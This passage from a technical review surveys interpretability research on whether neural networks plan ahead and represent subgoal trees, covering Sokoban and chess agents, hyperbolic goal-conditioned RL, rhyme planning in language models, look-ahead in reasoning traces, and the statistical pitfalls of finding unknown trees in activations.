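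The flat encoder had the most trouble with deep and distant partial solutions, which it placed at nearly the same distance. We would expect a squared-distance embedding to do something similar, because its ordinary distance grows only with the square root of tree distance. The comparison therefore shows that hyperbolic space made this training task easier, but not what shape the tree has in the model's own activations.

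In a second stage, Liu and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction of a promising next step from the current partial solution. They inserted this direction into the model's input as an extra token after each step and fine-tuned the model to use it. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.5 percent on MATH-500, compared with 74.4 percent for the flat version and 70.0 percent for the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

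Most of the improvement may not depend on the geometry. In a single training run, fine-tuning on the same ranked steps without the tree or the extra token reached 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for the full method. But the token does affect the trained model. Accuracy fell to 70.2 percent when Liu and colleagues removed it, to 65.2 percent when they reversed its direction, and to 71.4 percent when they replaced it with a token from an unrelated problem.

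These causal effects are clear, though they come from a signal that the researchers added and trained the model to follow. They show that a language model can learn to use directions from a hyperbolic map of its options, but not whether ordinary models form such a map on their own.

### Trees that come with the problem

In all these experiments, the structure comes from the problem or from the researchers' description of it. Dawes and colleagues draw the tree in the prompt, and the rules of a ProofWriter problem determine which statements follow from which. The search tree in HyperGuide exists only because Liu and colleagues sampled many solutions. A model may encode such a structure in processing the problem, just as it encodes the grammar of a sentence. This would not show that the model had set itself a goal and divided that goal into subgoals.

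The GSM8K graphs in the H-probe study come closest to a model's own plan, since they describe solutions that the model wrote. But each step's activations came from the words that state the step, so the step was already written. A better test would use problems that a model could reasonably divide in several ways. If a probe could predict from activations at the start which division the model would follow, the tree would have to come from the model's own choice.

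## Plans inside networks that play games and reach goals

The rules of a game fix the goal, but the player has to work out how to reach it. If researchers can read a plan in a network before it makes its moves, the network must have worked out that plan. They have found such plans in networks that play Sokoban and chess. In both games the plan is spread over the squares of the board, and nobody has found a subgoal tree in it. Other researchers give agents a geometry that suits trees, but the tree may then reflect the maze the agent is in rather than its goals.

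### A plan drawn on the board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates all these numbers three times, and each update is called a tick.

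Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", so a probe that takes the 32 activations at one square as input has only 160 weights. Such a probe can't compute a route from a single square, but it still did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input barely helped, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

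When the answers are drawn as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow with each tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grow at once. In one example, a direct route appears first but turns out to be blocked, and a longer one replaces it. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves.

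To find out whether the agent follows the arrows, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way:

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same, random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, random vectors |
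|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance can push the agent off the short route. Their success also varied widely between sets. Even so, the gap is large enough to conclude that the agent uses the information the probes decode.

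### How routes grow and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network keeps 96 numbers for every square, which they call channels, and they found that 59 of these hold pieces of the plan, such as that a box on this square will go right. When they erased the memory of these 59 channels at every step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3 percent, while erasing the 37 channels that don't hold pieces of the plan lowered it by only 10.5 percent.

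Because the plan sits in individual channels, they could read the method from the network's weights:

1. The network activates direction channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. An active "right" channel switches on the same channel one square further along. Other weights do this in reverse, from the targets back towards the boxes. The weights for turning a corner are weaker, so routes run straight while they can.
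3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend a route also carry these back along it, which erases a dead end.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed. So the network briefly holds two branches of a search tree. But it represents both on the same board, and where routes cross, the arrows alone don't show which arrows belong to the same route.

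The network also doesn't have to measure a route's length to pick a short one. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, so a short route usually connects first.

Some channels are reserved for later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel represents it. The channels separate moves by how soon they happen, not by their level in a hierarchy.

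### Looking for subgoals in the map

A Sokoban level has an obvious subgoal tree, with solving the level at the root, one subgoal for each box, and the pushes as leaves. The arrows show the pushes. We can recover the subgoals by following the arrows from each box to a target, but then we are doing the grouping ourselves. Neither study identifies a vector that means "put this box on that target".

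The arrows would also give the wrong distances. Suppose two boxes each have to go right and then down. In the subgoal tree, the two pushes of one box are 2 apart, and pushes of different boxes are 4 apart. But in the part of the activations that the probes read, the two pushes to the right look the same and differ from the pushes down, so the pushes would cluster by direction rather than by box. Another part of the activations might still identify the box. To find out, researchers could train a probe to tell whether two squares lie on the same box's route, and test it on pairs that are equally far apart on the board.

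The edits don't distinguish a subgoal tree from a plain map. When Bush and colleagues sent one box the long way round, they counted the edit as a success only if the agent still put the other three on their targets. The other boxes should be unaffected if the agent uses a subgoal tree, but also if it uses a plain map, because the edit changed only squares that concern one box.

Bush and colleagues had guessed from the rules of Sokoban what to probe for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents the trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the original results. On average, the teams recovered 75.8 percent of the 11 findings, but they missed that the network plans from both ends. The underlying language models may have been trained on the 2025 paper, though other research systems built on the same models recovered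 at most 19.2 percent. Du and Chung say those systems failed because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, a serious risk for anyone looking for a plan of unknown form.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network alone. It proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers and has one vector for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. The third move in a puzzle, counting both players' moves, is the one Leela would make after the opponent's reply.

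The researchers tested for look-ahead in three ways. First, they altered a detail of the position, such as a single piece, and copied the resulting activation for one square into the run on the original position. In layer 10, copying the activation for the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. Second, they found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Third, they used a probe that identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent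 on an untrained network.

These results concern one line of play, in puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, between which Leela was about evenly split. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if later moves in both lines affect Leela's choice.

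Cruz's result is good evidence that Leela represents two lines at once, at least when it does not clearly favor one, but much weaker evidence of a search tree. Each line was only three moves long, and the experiment did not look for further branching within a line. A chess search tree also alternates between the players, but disturbing the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect, although probes could decode some of those moves. Cruz also traced look-ahead to the fifth move and, weakly, to the seventh, but leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

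Even a correctly decoded plan may not predict what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer yielded the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that Leela solved.

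Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and Leela's last layers favour safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from this preference, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Without steering, someone who predicted Leela's move from the winning line in its middle layers would have been wrong on every puzzle.

### Agents with a built-in geometry

In the Sokoban and chess studies, researchers read a plan from what is stored at each square. In some other agents, the distance between two vectors has a meaning by design. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals, many of them in mazes. The agent's critic, which evaluates possible actions, computes one vector for the current state and action and another for the goal. The closer the two are, the better the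 action. Training moves a state's vector towards places the robot reached later in the same run and away from places it reached in other runs. Klein and colleagues compared critics that measure this distance in flat space with ones that use hyperbolic space.

Klein and colleagues first measured the shape of a maze, without any network. They sampled 300 points in a U-shaped maze and calculated δ_rel in the doubled convention, starting with nearby points and gradually extending the horizon. As the horizon grew, δ_rel fell when they measured distances along the shortest route but rose when they used straight-line distances through the walls. They conclude that the maze is close to flat at short range and tree-like at long range.

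But a U-shaped corridor has no branches. In a straight corridor of width *w*, the distance between two points is at most *w* more than their distance measured along the corridor. Distances along a line have a δ of 0, and each sum in the four-point test contains two distances, so the two largest sums can differ by at most 2*w*. δ is therefore at most *w*, however long the corridor is. If the corridor is 20 times as long as it is wide, the doubled δ_rel is at most 0.1. Bends shouldn't change this bound much if we measure distance along the route. The maze looks like a tree because it is close to a line, which is a tree without forks. The ratio suggested earlier for detecting a real branch doesn't help, since it is also 0 for points along a line. We would have to reconstruct the tree and check it for forks.

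The hyperbolic critics learned the routes better than the flat critics. Klein and colleagues compared goals that were at similar straight-line distances but whose routes differed in length by at least 10 units. The hyperbolic critics more often placed the goal with the longer route further away. The flat critics tended to direct the robot straight at the wall.

Flat networks can make up for some of this with depth. In one maze for a four-legged robot, called the Ant, a hyperbolic agent with 4 layers did as well as flat agents with 16 or 32. In a maze for a humanoid robot, a hyperbolic agent with 64 layers spent about 240 steps at the goal, compared with about 100 for a 1,024-layer flat agent from an earlier study. Klein and colleagues also trained agents on fixed recordings, where the success rates on five of the eight tasks were as follows:

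| Task | Flat | Hyperbolic critic only | Hyperbolic critic and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 16.9% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Ant, medium maze, combining pieces of recorded runs | 43.7% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 60.2% | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 23.5% | 20.5% | 24.9% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 5.9% | 10.7% | 16.8% |

The evidence that curvature matters is stronger here than for the hyperbolic language models. When Klein and colleagues changed only the curvature, from −0.5 to −0.01, the advantage disappeared in two of the Ant mazes, so the extra hyperbolic layer can't explain it. In an open arena, where the best route is a straight line, the humanoid did better the flatter the space was. But the hyperbolic agent won in a second open arena, where the Ant had to push a ball to a target. Klein and colleagues suggest that walking around the ball also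 requires curved paths.

*ProWorld* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) builds progress towards a goal into the geometry of its model. The model predicts how a scene will change after each action, and it plans by comparing imagined sequences of actions. In training, it takes two moments from the same run, treats the earlier one as the parent of the later one, and is trained to place the later one within a cone that points from the earlier one towards the goal. Over four tasks, ProWorld succeeded 9.67 percentage points more often on average than LeWM, a similar model in flat space.

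Most of that gain may come from the imposed order rather than the curvature. On a task with a cube, ProWorld succeeded 78 percent of the time with the cones and 62 percent without them, while LeWM achieved 71 percent. The order comes from when each moment occurred, so every run contributes a chain from start to goal. The model learns that some states are further along than others, but this training gives it no information about which steps serve the same subgoal.

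### Tree-shaped surroundings

A tree-like environment can make an agent's activations tree-like even if the agent has no tree of goals. Klein and colleagues' critic networks, for example, compute the vector for a state and action without the goal as input, so the vector is the same whether the robot is heading for the far end of the maze or the next corner. Any tree these vectors form must describe the maze and how the robot moves through it, since a subgoal tree would have to change with the goal.

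The same problem affects agents trained without any special geometry. In 2023, Edoardo Cetin and colleagues measured δ_rel in the learned representations of game-playing agents and argued that the states of a game evolve like a tree. Klein and colleagues point out that Cetin's team did not test whether the environments themselves were tree-like.

Suppose a robot cooks our pasta dinner in a house with the pot and stove in one room, the tomatoes and garlic in another, and a hallway between them. The floor plan has the same shape as the subgoal tree, with the hallway in place of the dinner and the rooms in place of the subgoals. If the robot's activations encoded only its location, they would place "fill the pot" near "turn on the stove" and far from "chop the tomatoes". They could pass a distance-probe test and would have a low δ. Removing the subspace the probe found would also disrupt the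 cooking, because the robot would lose the information about its location.

To separate the two trees, researchers need to change one and keep the other. They could move the tomatoes next to the stove, which changes the floor plan but not the recipe. Or they could leave the house unchanged and have the robot play the invented game with the door and the lamp, which groups the same actions differently. They should then compare activations from the same spot in the house under both tasks, so that the robot's location can't explain any difference.

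### Subgoals that move around

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues come closest to finding representations of subgoals that don't depend on the layout. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visit coloured places in a set order. The places and walls vary between levels, and the training data don't include the agents' goals. In a grid world, a linear probe could still read the current subgoal from the activations, and its confidence rose as the agent's behaviour gave more evidence of that subgoal. Location alone can't explain the probe's success, since the same colours appear in different places.

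For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small linear change to the activations that makes the network pursue that subgoal. When they switched these changes on in the right order, the network completed sequences that were longer than those in its training data and combined the subgoals in new ways. They then trained a second network, without subgoal labels, to produce such changes. It learned to keep one change active for many steps and to switch when the agent moved on to another subgoal.

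This gives us vectors for subgoals, but the tasks are lists, not trees. In the experiment with labels, the researchers also supplied the order, so its success doesn't show that the network holds the rest of the list while it works on one item. A task with subgoals inside subgoals would be a better test. If the network used a tree, we should be able to tell from its activations during a small subgoal which larger subgoal it serves, even when the same small subgoal appears in two different tasks.

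## How far ahead language models plan and whether they hold branches

A plan can appear as a tree in a network's activations only if the network holds several steps or alternatives at once. The Sokoban network stores each step at the square it concerns. A language model has no such board and writes one token at a time, so it might work out each step only when it reaches that step. Studies that looked for longer plans in rhymes, mazes, written reasoning and a board game found that models can choose a word or a short route in advance, and sometimes hold two alternatives. None of these studies shows a model using an unwritten plan as large as our dinner tree.

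### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model planned the rhyme in advance or improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, the researchers broke its activations into features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

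When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had no effect at tokens other than the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

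In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use two conditions to distinguish planning from prediction. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. The "rabbit" features meet both, since they promote "rabbit" and also the earlier word "like". This is strong evidence that a language model can use a plan it has not written down. But as a search tree, the plan has only three nodes, a choice and its two alternatives.

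### Rhymes in open models

The Anthropic study covers a few examples from one closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average activations on first lines with one rhyme sound, such as "-ing", and on first lines with another, such as "-ight". Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line made most models use the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. For example, one model's line ending changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan ahead.

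Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious about the five Qwen3 models they studied, which have up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could also change the rhyme, in about 40 percent of cases for the larger models. But the words a model then wrote before the rhyme fit the new rhyme no better than its original words did. The features in the larger models suggested a simpler method, in which the model starts the second line with little planning, detects near the end that a rhyme is due, and uses the first line to get the sound.

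Looking back at the first line for a rhyme could explain much of what Maar and colleagues found. If a model does this, changing the activation there changes the rhyme, even without a plan. The average over "-ight" lines also carries some of the meaning of words like "night" and "light", which could alter the words before the rhyme. In another test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models complete what was left. All the models found the right rhyme more often than chance. But the two lines of a couplet usually share a topic, and a line about birds might lead a model to "sing" even if the rhyme wasn't planned.

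In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break separately from the last word of the first line. In the largest models they studied from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, a linear probe could predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 percent of the completed lines, although this figure comes from only five pairs of couplets and could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The probe results alone would therefore have suggested a plan at the line break in all three models, even though only Gemma used the information there.

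Rhyme is also a special case because the first line restricts a word about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

There is also good evidence that Qwen3 plans over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested planning only two words ahead, using sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

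### Maps and moves in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model saw each grid in full as text, with sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and chose one move at a time. In the grid with the key and the locked door, described at the start, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the grid had no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs.

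The researchers trained their probes on grids with a single goal and no key, using activations from a few tokens just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. The first probe predicted what was on a square from an activation and the square's coordinates. A small neural network trained as this probe was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the network placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. If those positions are spread evenly, always guessing the centre would miss by about seven squares. The activations therefore contain a rough map of the grid in the prompt, though this map is not yet a plan.

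A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The score is the share of runs in which it got the first few moves all correct:

| Moves correct in a row | Best-performing probe | When the activations were taken | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | After reasoning | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Before reasoning | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Before reasoning | 0.006% |

Random guessing is too weak a baseline because routes often run straight. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time. Repeating that prediction for the next four moves would get all five right in 7.3 percent of runs if about 18 percent of routes started with five moves in the same direction. The probe could do this even when predicting all the moves at once, because every prediction uses the same activations. A better baseline would predict the first move as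 accurately as the probe does and then repeat it.

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but longer sequences of moves harder, and the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from its surroundings to the next move. They also replaced activations with ones from grids where the agent or goal was in a different place. At the tokens where the probes worked, replacing a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the decoded moves. Because the plan probe was never applied to a grid with a key, we also don't know whether the activations represented the key as a subgoal.

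### Reading ahead in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this text can be predicted from the model's activations while it reasons. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes an activation through a small trained network. One version predicts up to eight of the following tokens, another predicts the final answer, and a third predicts the total length of the reasoning. They applied it to 12 sets of problems, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on such problems.

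One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The models went through the list one digit at a time. After the second-to-last digit, the probe predicted the final answer with 51 percent accuracy in both models, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. After the last digit, its accuracy jumped to 94 percent in Qwen3-32B and 97 percent in the smaller model. On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probe often did better than chance within the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

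The other two versions of the probe also found little foresight. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. Accuracy stayed higher on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Predictions of how long the reasoning would be were poor on most tasks. They were good on the digit-counting task, but there the length depends mainly on the length of the list, which the model can see.

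Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a short planning horizon. Their results support this for the answer and the exact wording, but a model could have a plan without knowing either. For example, it could represent "go through the digits, then check whether the count is odd" from the start without knowing the answer, and eight tokens may cover only part of one step. Predicting length comes closer to testing for an overall plan, but a model could know its main steps without knowing how many words each will take. Tele-Lens is therefore weak evidence against a small subgoal tree, but better evidence against the idea that a model solves the whole problem internally before writing out the solution.

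### Holding two routes at once

The studies so far mostly looked for a single future. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also looked for alternatives the model doesn't choose. They trained small language models, about the size of the smallest GPT-3, to find a route between two nodes of a graph. Each prompt lists the graph's edges in random order.

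The researchers used a compression network instead of a probe. The network reduces a large set of activations to one code from a fixed list. One code summarises the activations over the whole prompt in every layer but the last, and another summarises the last-layer activation from which the model produces a later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

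In models trained on an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but in the route-finding models it stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt shared more information with the second node after the start than with the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal. How far ahead a model plans therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

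To test for branches, they built graphs with two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. They looked at problems the model solved, and compared how much information the prompt's code shared with the correct route that the model did not take and with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that it shared more with the unused correct route:

| Nodes in the route | Training | Ratio | Routes solved |
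|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Predict the next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Predict several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

A search tree of the two short routes, with the destination at the end of both branches, has seven nodes, as many as the dinner tree. The tree for the long routes would have 11. These counts are upper limits, because a model could get a ratio above 1 by marking which nodes lie on some route to the goal, without tracking their order. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations to test whether the unused route affects the model's choice.

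Even if the model holds both routes, this method can't show that they form a tree geometrically. Mutual information stays the same if we relabel the codes, so it doesn't measure distances. The prompt's code also covers many tokens and layers, and the two routes may never appear together in a single activation.

Models that reason without words provide more direct evidence of alternatives in a single activation. These models feed a vector back into themselves as the next input, rather than a token as ordinary models do. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studies such a model on a graph-search task. At each step, the vector was most similar to the vectors of the nodes from which the search would continue. These similarities reveal a set of nodes but not a tree, because they don't show which node led to which.

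Language models may not easily learn to hold several candidates in one vector after ordinary training. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds signs of this only in models trained from scratch to reason this way. In existing language models adapted to do so, the candidates collapsed into one or the model used a shortcut that did not need them.

### Search trees in written reasoning

A reasoning model can also write its alternatives down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each reasoning trace into a search tree. The children of the root are the moves the model considered, their children are the opponent's replies, and so on. In checks, these trees closely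 matched ones people made.

The average depth of these trees ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for human players of the same game, increasing with skill. The comparison is only approximate because the earlier researchers inferred the human trees from the players' moves, whereas the models' trees come from what they wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no clear difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves.

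Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models acted on the deeper parts of their trees. They scored positions with a formula that counts patterns such as three pieces in a row, and compared two ways of predicting a model's move. The full-tree method scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back to the root, assuming that each player picks the best option. The myopic method scores only the positions right after each first move. The myopic method predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. Where only one method was right, it was the myopic method in 1,236 cases and the full-tree method in 512. In earlier research on human players, tree search had predicted moves better.

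Even though the play is called "myopic" here, the formula's patterns include a little lookahead. For example, the formula lowers the score when the opponent has three in a row with an open end, because the opponent is about to win. Among the formula's settings, only the weight a model gave to its opponent's threats predicted how often that model won.

Chen and colleagues also removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and let the models choose again. The table shows how often the move changed:

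| Removed, along with the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but removing the deeper analysis hardly changes it. The deeper analysis may still have been useful when the model wrote it. It may have led the model to write later that the same move is safe, for example, and that remark could remain in the text after the deeper analysis is removed. The myopic method's better predictions don't depend on the wording in this way, so they are stronger evidence that the models make little use of deep search.

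A tree that a model writes out in text also need not exist in any single activation. The model can write one branch, then the next, and look back at the text when it chooses among them, so its activations at each token need to contain only enough information to continue.

### How large a tree could be present

The results differ partly because the tasks and methods do. A rhyme or a route restricts later tokens from the start, so preparing for them early is useful, while most ordinary text offers little reason to do so. The chess network discussed earlier also learned a task that rewards foresight. As for methods, probes found information about the future in several models that did not seem to use it. Tele-Lens reports myopia about future text, while the four-in-a-row study reports myopia about future moves.

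| Task and model | Largest plan the result supports | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, Claude 3.5 Haiku | A choice between two words | Yes |
| Rhyme, Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | One rhyme | Yes |
| Grid world, GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) | One path of a few moves | Not shown |
| Long reasoning, Qwen3-32B (Xu and colleagues) | The next few tokens, with larger steps untested | Not tested |
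| Graph routes, small models (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Two routes, with 7 to 11 nodes | Not tested |
| Four-in-a-row, 13 models (Chen and colleagues) | A written tree several moves deep | Mostly the first level |

These are the largest plans the evidence supports, but models may hold larger ones. As we saw earlier, the activations have room for much larger trees. The models whose activations or reasoning these researchers examined are all weaker than the best models of late 2026, and both rhyme studies that closely compared model sizes found more signs of planning in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even when the model failed to prepare for it. Models trained by reinforcement on their own outputs must continue from any mistakes they make, which may encourage planning.

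The confirmed plans are too small to test for tree-shaped geometry. The distances among any three vectors fit some tree exactly, so the four-point test is uninformative for the choice between "rabbit" and "habit". To test a larger plan, researchers would probably have to collect vectors from many tokens, and the model may never hold the whole tree at once.

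## What finding an unknown plan from geometry would require

Almost every study so far began with a known tree and looked for it in a network. The image classifier of Nguyen and colleagues shows how much knowing the tree helps. Given the hierarchy, their method explains a picture of a cat by working down from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat", while a method that treats all concepts alike can wrongly include "vehicle".

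Someone looking for an unknown plan has to find the nodes and edges without a known hierarchy to guide them, then show that the tree isn't an artifact of their search.

### Some tree always fits

Nothing in a network marks which vectors are the nodes. A 100-token prompt has 100 activations at each layer, and there are about 16 billion ways to choose seven of them. The right vectors might also be averages over several tokens.

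Even if we knew the seven vectors, we would still have to find the edges. By Cayley's formula, *n* labelled nodes can form *n*^(*n*−2) different trees, so seven nodes can form 7^5 = 16,807. Of these, 630 have the shape of the dinner tree. If we test all 16,807 with a test that noise passes one time in a thousand, we should expect about 17 to pass on noise alone. The distances among seven random vectors are nearly equal but differ slightly, and we estimate that distances in the best-fitting tree would have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with them by chance. That is more than twice the best correlation for distance that Dawes and colleagues found on arithmetic problems, where the graph was fixed in advance.

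Clustering isn't enough to find an unknown plan. The usual hierarchical method merges the two closest points, then the next closest, and continues until one cluster remains. Seven points always produce six merges and therefore a tree, even if the points are random. The method also puts every point at the end of a branch, so "make a pasta dinner" could never be the root. A more informative test is whether a tree fitted to half of an agent's runs also fits the other half. That rules out noise, but a tree that comes from the layout of the kitchen would also fit both halves.

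Real plans often aren't trees. If the sauce also needs the stove, "turn on the stove" has two parents, and the dinner, water, stove and sauce form a loop of four edges. Their three sums in the four-point test are 4, 2 and 2, so δ is 1. The largest distance in the plan is still 4, so δ_rel is 0.25, compared with 0 for the original tree. A single shared step can therefore make a perfectly encoded plan look far from tree-like.

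Plans also change, as when the Sokoban network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Averaging activations over a whole run would mix the old plan with the new one. The network's plan was also spread over the squares of the board, so no single vector contained all of it.

### Sparse autoencoders and absorbed features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for nodes without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

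*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f_i* *d_i*.

Here *b* is a constant vector, *d_i* is the vector of feature *i*, and *f_i* is how strongly that feature is active. Training favours sums that are accurate and use few active features, so almost all the *f_i* are 0 for any given input. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The pressure to use few features can damage a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) describes a feature for female names alongside a more specific one for "Lily". The autoencoder can use one fewer feature for "Lily" by having the specific feature also represent that the name is female, which leaves the general feature active for every female name except Lily. This is called feature absorption. In a cooking agent, a feature for "turn on the stove" could absorb "boil the water" in the same way. The feature for boiling water would then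 be active only while the agent filled the pot, and the tree would lose the edge between boiling the water and turning on the stove.

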